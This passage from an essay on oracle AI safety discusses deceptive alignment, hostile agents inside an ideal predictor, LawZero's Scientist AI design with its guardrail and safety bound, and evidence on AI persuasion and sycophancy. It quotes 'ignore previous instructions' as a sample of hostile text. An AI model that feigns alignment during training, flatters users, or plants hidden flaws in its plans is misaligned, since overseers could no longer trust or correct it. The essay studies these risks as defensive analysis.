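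The safety of each design depends on that expectation. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to influence its readers if its only goal is a high score on hidden answers. If training instead gave it the goal of having events match its published forecasts, it could gain by influencing readers, although its reward for a published forecast would still be zero. Hudson's forecasters must aim to beat each other. Two copies of one model that both aimed for the highest total score could both understate the better repair and get −0.56 each instead of −0.69. BoMAI must aim only for reward in the current episode. If it also aimed for reward in later episodes, it could gain from what the operator did after leaving the room.

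## Could a system trained only for accuracy still have goals?

Training scores a system's answers, so two systems that give the same answers get the same score, even if one has its own aim and is accurate only because accuracy serves that aim. A record of accurate answers therefore doesn't show that a system pursues only accuracy. Training could produce an aim that nobody chose, or the system could copy the goals of the people whose text it learned from. Its best explanation of the data could also include agents who want to influence its answers.

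### Aims that nobody chose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe the danger that training could give a system aims nobody chose. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches among possible outputs or plans for one that does well by some internal standard. Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that reduce error. If it finds a network that also searches, that network has its own standard, which may differ from the training objective. They compare this with evolution, which favoured genes that left many copies but produced people who use contraception.

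A predictor might well search through possible actions to make its forecasts. Looking for good moves helps it forecast a chess player's next move, and working out where a leak is likely to be helps it forecast where a water company will dig. It can make both forecasts without having the goal of winning the game or finding the leak. But a network that can work out other people's plans already has many of the abilities it would need to make its own, and training it only for accuracy creates no direct pressure to remove them.

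Hubinger and colleagues call the most worrying case *deceptive alignment*. The network has an aim that extends beyond the current round of training, understands that training will change it if it answers badly, and expects training to end, so it answers accurately until training can no longer change it. Resetting the machine between questions would not help, because the aim is in the weights, which the reset restores. All three conditions have to hold, though, and it isn't clear why a system scored on one forecast at a time would form an aim that outlasts the forecast.

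Recognising that it is being trained may be the easiest condition for a system to meet. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, reported in 2026 that language models can recognise dropout applied to their internal activity. Developers have used dropout mainly during training, so a model that notices it has a possible clue that it is being trained, though it would still need a reason to exploit that clue.

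### Goals copied from text

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of human writing. The writers had goals, so a good predictor has to represent those goals. Given the opening of a letter from a man begging to keep his job, the model will continue with the arguments such a man would use. The letter may persuade its reader even if nothing in the model has the goal of keeping the job.

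Suppose a water company's files contain hundreds of replies in which managers assure residents that the pipes are sound. A language model trained on those files could accurately predict what a manager would write when asked whether an old water main is safe. The managers' wish to avoid blame would then shape the model's answer, even though its training rewarded only accurate prediction of text. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Anthropic has found that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way.

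*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how people might get useful work from a predictor of this kind. They would describe a situation and have the model predict what comes next, rather than give it a task. For example, they could supply the title and date of an outstanding paper on AI safety and have the model predict the text, which would ideally match what a brilliant researcher would write.

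However, an AI may be the more likely author of the requested paper. To use invented figures, suppose AI systems produce 10 per cent of the papers that fit the description, and one AI paper in ten and one human paper in a hundred meet the requested standard. AI systems then wrote about 53 per cent of the papers that meet it. If the user sets a higher standard, which only one AI paper in a hundred and one human paper in a million meet, the AI share rises to 99.9 per cent. Asking for better work can therefore change the predicted author. If that author is an AI with hostile aims, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write, including any deception.

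Hubinger and his co-authors suggest describing a situation in which a powerful AI is unlikely to have written the answer, such as an earlier date or a world where something has held back AI development. This should help with requests that are not far beyond what people can do. It helps less with more ambitious requests, because at some point no human could plausibly have written the answer.

### Hypotheses with agents inside them

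Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a stranger possibility in 2016 in a post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?* It concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. This predictor considers every program that could have produced its data, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of

2^(−ℓ).

It discards programs that contradict the data and forecasts with the rest. Short programs therefore count for much more than long ones.

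Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. These beings could work out that someone uses such a predictor to make important decisions. They could then write a correct copy of the predictor's data in an easily described place in their universe, followed by a continuation of their choice. A program that simulates their universe and reads out that place would match all the data so far, and would forecast well until a decision came up that the beings cared about.

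The competing program simulates our universe and outputs the data from the right sensor or file. It must specify which one, and picking one place out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. The beings can choose a place that takes few bits to describe and concentrate on data that people use for important decisions. If this makes their program 20 bits shorter than the competing one, it starts with about a million times the weight. More data won't change that ratio as long as both programs predict the data correctly.

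No real training method could run such programs, since each would have to simulate a universe whose inhabitants worked out what happens in ours. A method that penalises long computations would favour the honest program. Christiano's argument is therefore a poor forecast of what next year's language models will do. It is a bigger problem for a design that defines a safe answer as one close to an ideal predictor's answer, because the ideal predictor might itself be unsafe.

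### LawZero's Predictor

LawZero's proposal centres on such an ideal and is the fullest current answer to all three worries. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier oracle research, which looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed. The proposal is to train the boxed AI so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences.

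The central component of Scientist AI, the *Predictor*, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its builders train it from random weights, rather than from an existing language model, on a dataset they fix in advance. Unlike a language model with a document store, it therefore has no background knowledge from text outside that dataset.

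Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give each statement after starting from a broad prior and taking account of the whole dataset. Write D for the dataset, P₀ for the prior and Q for the Predictor. Training tries to make

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

for every statement y and context x. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers follow from the prior and the data, with no regard for what the answers will bring about. An honest Predictor can still be wrong.

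### Recording who said what

Before training, a program has to sort every record into one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that somebody said something, along with the source, place and date. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards goes into the dataset as a true record that the society made the claim. A remark such as "Red is the best color", which is neither true nor false, is recorded the same way. When in doubt, the program should classify a record as a communication act.

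For example, if the sorting program labels the clerk's false entry about the half-replaced water main as a factual observation, the Predictor's target treats the replacement as certain, and no later evidence can correct the error. If the label is instead "the clerk wrote that the main was replaced", the Predictor can estimate how likely clerks are to write this when it isn't true.

Nobody has yet published a complete method for sorting factual statements from claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program must achieve but say they don't provide a finished algorithm. Their examples suggest the boundary will be hard to draw. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although researchers inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Yet Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as claims. Even a water meter reading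 usually reaches the dataset as somebody's record of what the meter showed.

### Estimating whether the claim is true

Labelling alone would give the system a lot of information about what people say but little about whether they are right. The design therefore adds a hidden variable for the truth of each claim. For a record of someone claiming X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations.

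Let X be the statement that the contractor replaced the whole main. Suppose that X has a 70 per cent chance before anyone looks at the records, that the clerk would make this entry 95 per cent of the time if X were true, and that he would make it 30 per cent of the time if only half the main had been replaced. Then

P(X | entry) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.88.

Now an invoice turns up for only half the necessary pipe. If the chance of such an invoice is 2 per cent when X is true and 80 per cent when X is false, the probability of X falls to about 16 per cent. The Predictor can explain both records with one hidden fact (half the main is still old) and a mistake by the clerk.

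There are too many possible hidden facts to consider them all, so a second learned component, the *Explainer*, proposes a small set that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor then estimates their probabilities. The system can average the results over several sets and show the sets to the user as its reasoning. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statements could be the steps of a proof sketch.

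Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to favor facts over patterns of speech as explanations, because one fact can explain many claims made by different people in different places. They present this as an assumption for later experiments to test. It is plausible when people make errors independently, but a consistent falsehood can also explain many records. If every crew worked from the same wrong map, the false claim that the map is right would explain thousands of job sheets until someone dug in the wrong place and found the error.

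The labels also don't remove human goals from what the Predictor knows. The paper argues that the design loses no ability compared with a language model, because a user can still ask for the probability that an author's next word was "please", then do the same for every other word. A short program could pick words according to those probabilities and write a whole letter, imitating people much as a language model does, even though the Predictor's own answers are still estimates of truth.

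### Training that ignores consequences

Training can still reward a system for influencing outcomes even if its target is correct. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. Under *consequence-invariant training*, no training signal may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. This restriction covers the objective, the rule for updating the weights, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

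This would have excluded the newspaper's practice of keeping whichever forecasting AI had the best record, since that record included bank runs the AI had caused. Developers may add such outcomes, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a later Predictor. Like the hospital's retrained survival model, that Predictor could learn from harm an earlier one had caused, but it would have no incentive to cause any.

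The Predictor can still forecast what its own answers will do. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal models, do(A) means that somebody makes A happen, as opposed to finding out that it happened. Asking for

Q(run | do(publish q))

gives the chance of a bank run if the newspaper publishes the forecast q. A surrounding program called the *Scaffold* can try different values and look for self-consistent forecasts, which in the bank example are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The Scaffold then chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as publishing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. It would announce 10 per cent and the bank would probably survive.

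When no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold picks one that is as close to self-consistent as possible. For the old main, that is again 31 per cent, the uninformative forecast that a score-maximising oracle would give.

### A symmetry test for hidden preferences

Bengio and colleagues also give consequence-invariance a mathematical form. Imagine relabelling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. A system with no preference between the relabelled futures should give matching answers before and after. If σ is the relabelling, the condition is

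Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the direction, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent turns out to be correct. The Predictor can therefore steer the number without losing accuracy. To steer it to 10, the Predictor would make upward moves more likely at both 5 and −5. But swapping up and down is one of the permitted relabellings, so a Predictor that makes upward moves more likely at 5 must make downward moves more likely at −5. A Predictor that satisfies the condition therefore can't steer the number to 10 from both places.

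The system could still steer towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The condition also constrains the system only where such symmetries exist. A bank run and a quiet week have different causes and effects, so it is hard to see how relabelling could swap them and leave everything else as likely as before. For outcomes that people care about, the direct ban on consequence-based signals probably does more than the symmetry to prevent steering. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two open.

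The ideal posterior provably satisfies the condition. A newly initialised network almost certainly won't, so the only requirement is that the training process treat symmetrical networks alike.

### Withholding risky answers

An honest answer can be dangerous, so the Scaffold checks each one before releasing it. It asks the Predictor for the chance of some harmful event H if the answer goes out, and the chance if the system returns "no prediction" instead. The comparison uses *log-odds*, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

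increase = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold).

If the increase reaches a threshold α, the user gets no prediction.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. Suppose the chance of harm would be 1 per cent if the system did not answer. Answering would then multiply the odds of harm by about 42 (a rise of 3.7 in log-odds), so the guardrail would withhold the answer under any sensible threshold.

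A guardrail that measures changes in risk by log-odds can allow large increases in the chance of harm when harm is already likely. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold an answer that raised the chance of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, because the log-odds would rise by 2.3. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 50 to 60 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.4. The designers would need a lower threshold, or a second rule, for situations that are already dangerous.

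The rule also depends on silence being the safe choice. If the water company's oracle withholds its warning about the old main, the main may burst. Somebody also has to define H, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a system optimizing against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition can be weaker, because the Predictor isn't supposed to be optimizing against anything.

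### The bound

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks. A Predictor that underestimated harm when its answers were dangerous would therefore approve those answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if, with the guardrail in place, deploying it raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. They define this increase using the ideal posterior's probabilities.

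Their theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. It sorts Predictors into narrow bands according to their *loss*, the training measure of how far they are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

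P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof takes a few lines. Let B stand for a band. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in the band times the share of its Predictors that are dangerous:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(B) × P(dangerous | B) ≤ Σ P(B) × C × R = C × R.

The last step holds because the chances of landing in each band add up to 1. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the bound would be 1, which excludes nothing. The mathematics is correct but doesn't establish how large R or C is, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

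| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior satisfies the symmetry condition | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, assuming that a finite C exists |
| R is small | Argued |
| C is small | Argued |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the ideal posterior | Assumed |
| The ideal posterior, with the guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |
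| Hidden statements keep the meaning people intend | Assumed, with supporting arguments |

The assumption about a whole deployment is stronger than it may look. If each released answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, 100 answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000, even though each answer could pass a guardrail with a threshold slightly above 0.1. The paper suggests fixed budgets or running totals but leaves the details for later.

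A simpler result does not require C to be small. If training reaches the ideal posterior, and that posterior is safe with its guardrail in place, then the finished system is safe too. The theorem is needed because real training does not reach the ideal posterior.

### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

The argument that R is small rests on coordination. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 messages in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

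0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

A geometric version gives similarly tiny probabilities. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If 10,000 of a million questions bear on the harm, a randomly pointed arrow has on average 1 per cent of its squared length in those 10,000 dimensions. The paper's formula gives a chance of less than one in 10⁸⁴⁹ that this share is at least 2 per cent.

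Both calculations depend on errors being spread at random. Neural networks reuse the same weights for many questions, so one systematic error can affect thousands of answers. Suppose one accurate network in a million had learned to treat any warmly worded message as safe, and this error alone made it dangerous. R would then be at least about one in a million, however many messages the harm required. The paper doesn't assume independence, and it acknowledges that the geometric advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where networks with the same loss commonly differ.

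An inner goal of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described would be such a common cause. A network with a goal doesn't have to make 10,000 separate errors by chance, because it can work out each one as needed. Bengio and colleagues reply that their argument holds whatever the source of the errors. The errors still move the network away from the ideal posterior, training penalises them, and no signal rewards the harm they would cause. They also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety, so that such errors are penalised.

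This reply works better against frequent errors than rare ones. If a network misjudged one safety question in a million, the error would add about a millionth of the usual penalty to its average loss on those questions, so training might never correct it. C could also be large without any reward for harm, if planning ability makes networks more accurate and networks that plan are more often dangerous. The paper proposes comparing networks with equal loss to see whether the features that guide training, such as the size of the gradients, also predict proxies for danger.

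R is harder to test because it describes randomly initialised networks that happen to be as accurate as trained ones, and nobody could collect a sample of those by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics and searching deliberately for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

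### If the ideal contains agents

Christiano's argument concerns the ideal posterior, so bringing the Predictor closer to it would not help. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, just as a historian can describe a tyrant without being one. If the best explanation of the data involved a hidden schemer, people could find the schemer by asking for explanations. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because a posterior that models the schemer well would assign a high probability to the harm it intends.

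That is a good answer when the schemer is part of the world being described. In Christiano's case, the agents choose the forecasts, including those of harm, so they could make a dangerous answer look safe. The theorem would not reveal this, because it uses the ideal posterior to define which Predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain a complicated harmful plan, but Christiano disputes this.

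They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This requirement counts against a hypothesis that forecasts well until 2030 and then changes its rules. It doesn't obviously count against agents who follow the rule "forecast accurately unless the answer matters to us", because that rule never changes.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

A predictor may also hold information that its answers don't reveal. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI had to model the theft to predict the image, so its model may include the fact that the diamond is gone. But a system trained to answer questions about the diamond could learn either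 to report what its model contains or to give the answer that a person watching the screen would believe. Both rules give the same answers whenever the human trainers judged correctly.

The Predictor's two kinds of record let users ask about a fact separately from what someone says about it. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a guard says the diamond is in the vault" are separate statements with different probabilities. The Explainer must state its reasons in words, and training penalises sets of reasons whose probabilities contradict one another. Bengio and colleagues argue that a factual statement with a secretly different meaning would explain the data less simply.

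In nearly every case that people have checked, "X is true" and "a careful person would conclude that X is true" fit the same records. The second interpretation might be easier to use for a model that already has to predict people's claims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is partial, since some beliefs in the network may not be expressible in words. They rely on the C × R bound to make coordinated harm from such beliefs unlikely.

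### What the safety case excludes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, described the framework as "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The paper claims less. Bengio and colleagues address only harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor, and exclude several other sources of danger:

- honest errors caused by too little data or computing power
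- deliberate misuse by people who receive accurate answers
- hostile queries, and data that somebody selected in order to steer the results
- agents that developers build on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors that interact with one another

They expect some resistance to hostile text. A document that says "ignore previous instructions" enters the system as a record that somebody wrote those words, and the Predictor isn't trained to obey instructions. An attacker could still target the labelling program, a problem they leave for future work.

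Excluding agents matters because many tasks require running experiments, searching databases or asking for missing information. Bengio and colleagues would put those activities in the Scaffold, where people can read the rules, and use the results only as context for the Predictor's next answer. If developers instead trained the Predictor on how well its own experiments turned out, they would bring back the signal that consequence-invariant training excludes, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

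The paper reports no experiments. It recommends comparing the Predictor's answers to "X" and "someone claimed X", checking whether the probabilities stay the same when questions are reworded or translated, and inspecting the Explainer's reasons. It also suggests retraining an existing language model on labelled data as a cheaper first test, although the safety argument would not cover such a model. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

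## How can answers do harm when the system neither acts nor escapes?

An oracle's answers can do harm even if its confinement works perfectly, because people read the answers and act on them. Perfect confinement means only that no information leaves the machine except through the answer channel, and that no operator releases the system the way some of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did in his games.

Some of this harm would require a hostile oracle, one that picks its answers for their bad effects. But an honest oracle, whose only aim is to report its best estimate, can also help a poisoner, mislead a careless reader or make its owner dangerously powerful. The counterfactual oracle and consequence-invariant training are meant to remove a system's reasons to manipulate people. They don't make a true answer harmless, which is why LawZero adds a guardrail.

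### True answers in the wrong hands

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many public facts is dangerous.

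An oracle could create an attention hazard even if all its documents are public, because its users want it to pick out the relevant fact. Short answers don't prevent this. If a poisoner asks whether a certain method would work, a "yes" could save them months of failed attempts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much answers help people without training. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.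 Nobody gave either group a protocol or technical advice.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers recorded. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

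The main result depends on a difference of one person, so we can conclude little from it either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence that these models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

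Some answers were of little use because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. An oracle that answers only in text would also be unable to show these things.

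A more capable oracle might not make the same mistakes, and the models in this trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Trained biologists might also gain more than beginners, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Since everyone in the trial had internet access, it measured only what the models added to public knowledge. People have proposed oracles largely to learn things that nobody has published, and the trial can't show how dangerous that knowledge would be.

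### How persuasive can an answer be?

A hostile oracle could try to persuade its readers to do something harmful, and an honest one could write persuasive text at its owner's request. The best evidence on how well either might persuade people comes from experiments on political opinions.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models moved opinion 8.3 points more than in the control group when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points more when told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

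A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. An oracle that resets after every answer would therefore lose some of its influence but probably keep most of it. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points. Keeping operators' names and e-mails out of the corpus may prevent blackmail, but these results suggest that it would do little to prevent persuasion.

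The number of checkable claims a model made mattered most for persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the most errors. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to supply information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

When the researchers told a model to make up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a side effect of making many claims quickly rather than a source of persuasion. An oracle with a well-checked corpus would probably mislead people less often, but it could be just as persuasive by carefully selecting true facts.

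Some people already argue for a living, so an oracle would pose a new kind of danger only if it argued better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared frontier models with increasingly skilled groups of people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

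| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers then restricted the AI to the debaters' typical length and pace, about 55 words per reply after a delay of about a minute and a half. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

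This is the best experimental support so far for limiting an oracle's answers. However, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

Whether people thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI also increased donations to charity. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

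Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. An operator could therefore wait before acting on an unusual recommendation, but a week would probably be too short.

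These experiments don't show that an oracle would try to persuade anyone, because the researchers told the models to persuade. The participants were also strangers who had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy. An engineer deciding whether to connect an oracle to a network has much better reasons to resist. But she may have to read its answers every day for years, while the longest of these conversations ended after ten exchanges.

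### Flattery and misplaced trust

Training can teach a system to please people without anyone telling it to. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warned that training by human feedback would teach an oracle that certain replies earn more reward and lead it to study the people giving the rewards. *Sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them too much, is a mild and now common form of what he feared.

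Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 internet forum posts about personal quarrels. Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent.

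The researchers had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. An earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, suggests this may be because the flattering replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. That analysis was exploratory, but a reply that leaves out the other person's side could well mislead a user even if every sentence in it is true.

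People also trusted the flattering model more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train an oracle on its users' ratings will therefore reward flattery. If the manager who approved a cheap repair asked whether it was sensible, such an oracle would tend to reassure him, although it has no plan and nothing to gain from the decision. Developers could remove this pressure by scoring answers against what happens to the pipe, but few questions about quarrels or management have an outcome that anyone could score.

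People may also trust a wrong answer that doesn't flatter them. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked people questions that AI models usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. Without AI, 44 per cent of answers were "I don't know" and 27 per cent were correct. With access to AI advice, these figures fell to 3 and 9 per cent. If both are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29 to 88 per cent. People's confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent.

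The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong, so these figures greatly exaggerate the harm that a good oracle would do. But they do show that people accepted advice where they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. Paying people for correct answers raised their accuracy with AI only from 9 to 16 per cent, still well below the 27 per cent they managed alone, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

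Another experiment gives an estimate of how much protection a human reader provides. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes a test in which 359 people could consult ChatGPT on reasoning questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. If people treated an oracle's answers the same way, and 950 of its 1,000 answers were right, they would reject about 10 of the 50 wrong answers and act on the other 40. They would also reject about 69 of the right ones, so most of their objections would be mistaken.

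Engineers who can test for a leak should do far better than people who have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. Explanations are a poor substitute for a test. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly improve them. The students' confidence didn't reliably indicate which of their answers were right.

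Even a knowledgeable system can leave users worse off if they can't get the information they need from it. Language models do well on medical tests, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,298 people in Britain, concluded that people trying to diagnose themselves were better off using an online search or their own judgement than a language model. An oracle that takes one question and gives one answer may make this problem worse, since it can't ask about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

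An organisation may come to depend on a system it no longer knows how to check. Armstrong imagines an oracle so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. Even an honest oracle could create this kind of dependence. If a water company stops training leak inspectors because the oracle finds leaks more cheaply, the company will have nobody to notice when the answers get worse.

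### Answers that are plans

When someone asks an oracle how to achieve something, the answer is a plan, and if people carry it out, the oracle has much of the influence that an agent would have. Suppose a water company asks how to halve its leakage, and the oracle recommends lowering the pressure at night. This would work, because less water escapes through cracks at lower pressure. But if the pressure falls too far, dirty groundwater can enter through the same cracks, and firefighters may not get enough water from the hydrants.

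An honest oracle could leave out both dangers because the question was only about leakage. If the engineers then asked what harm the plan might do, it would tell them. A hostile oracle could have chosen the plan for its side effects and would have no reason to mention them. Armstrong describes the extreme case, where a hostile oracle offers people brilliant technology containing "poison pills" they can't detect.

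Long plans are hard to review even when each step is simple. If a plan has twenty steps and reviewers judge each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that they judge all twenty correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

They also have to look for steps that are safe separately but not together, like closing the two valves. With twenty steps, there are 190 pairs to check.

Readers also receive a plan as a finished proposal, often with good reasons for every step. The experiments on persuasion and misplaced trust suggest that many people would find such a plan hard to reject. A hostile oracle might therefore not need to hide a flaw very well, especially if the plan offered what the reader hoped for.

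### The owner's advantage

Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage applies even if the oracle never misleads anyone.

A one-bit oracle is enough to show how large the advantage could be. Suppose its owner can bet at even odds every day on whether a share price will rise, and the oracle is right 55 per cent of the time. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proved in 1956 that the fastest long-run rate at which such a gambler's money can grow, measured in doublings per bet, is

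G = 1 − H(e),

where e is the chance of a wrong tip. This is the same formula as the capacity of a noisy covert channel. With e = 0.45, G is about 0.007. The owner would stake a tenth of his money each time, and after 250 bets he would typically have about three and a half times what he started with. Real markets charge fees, and prices move against anyone who trades on a large scale, so the true gain would be smaller. But the owner gets it from a single bit a day, with an oracle that is wrong almost as often as it is right.

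Hackenburg and colleagues discuss two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The companies, campaigns and governments with the most money could get the best systems and use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. Even with equal access, developers could decide which positions their models argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and campaigns compete with richer rivals, so the effect on power depends on who can use it and at what price.

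Confinement makes equal access less likely. An oracle on one sealed machine can answer only a limited number of questions, and its operators have good security reasons to keep strangers away from it. The security measures that protect the public would then also prevent people from using the oracle or finding out what its owners have asked. Making the oracle more honest would not help, because a more reliable oracle gives its owners a larger advantage.

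### Rules for choosing questions

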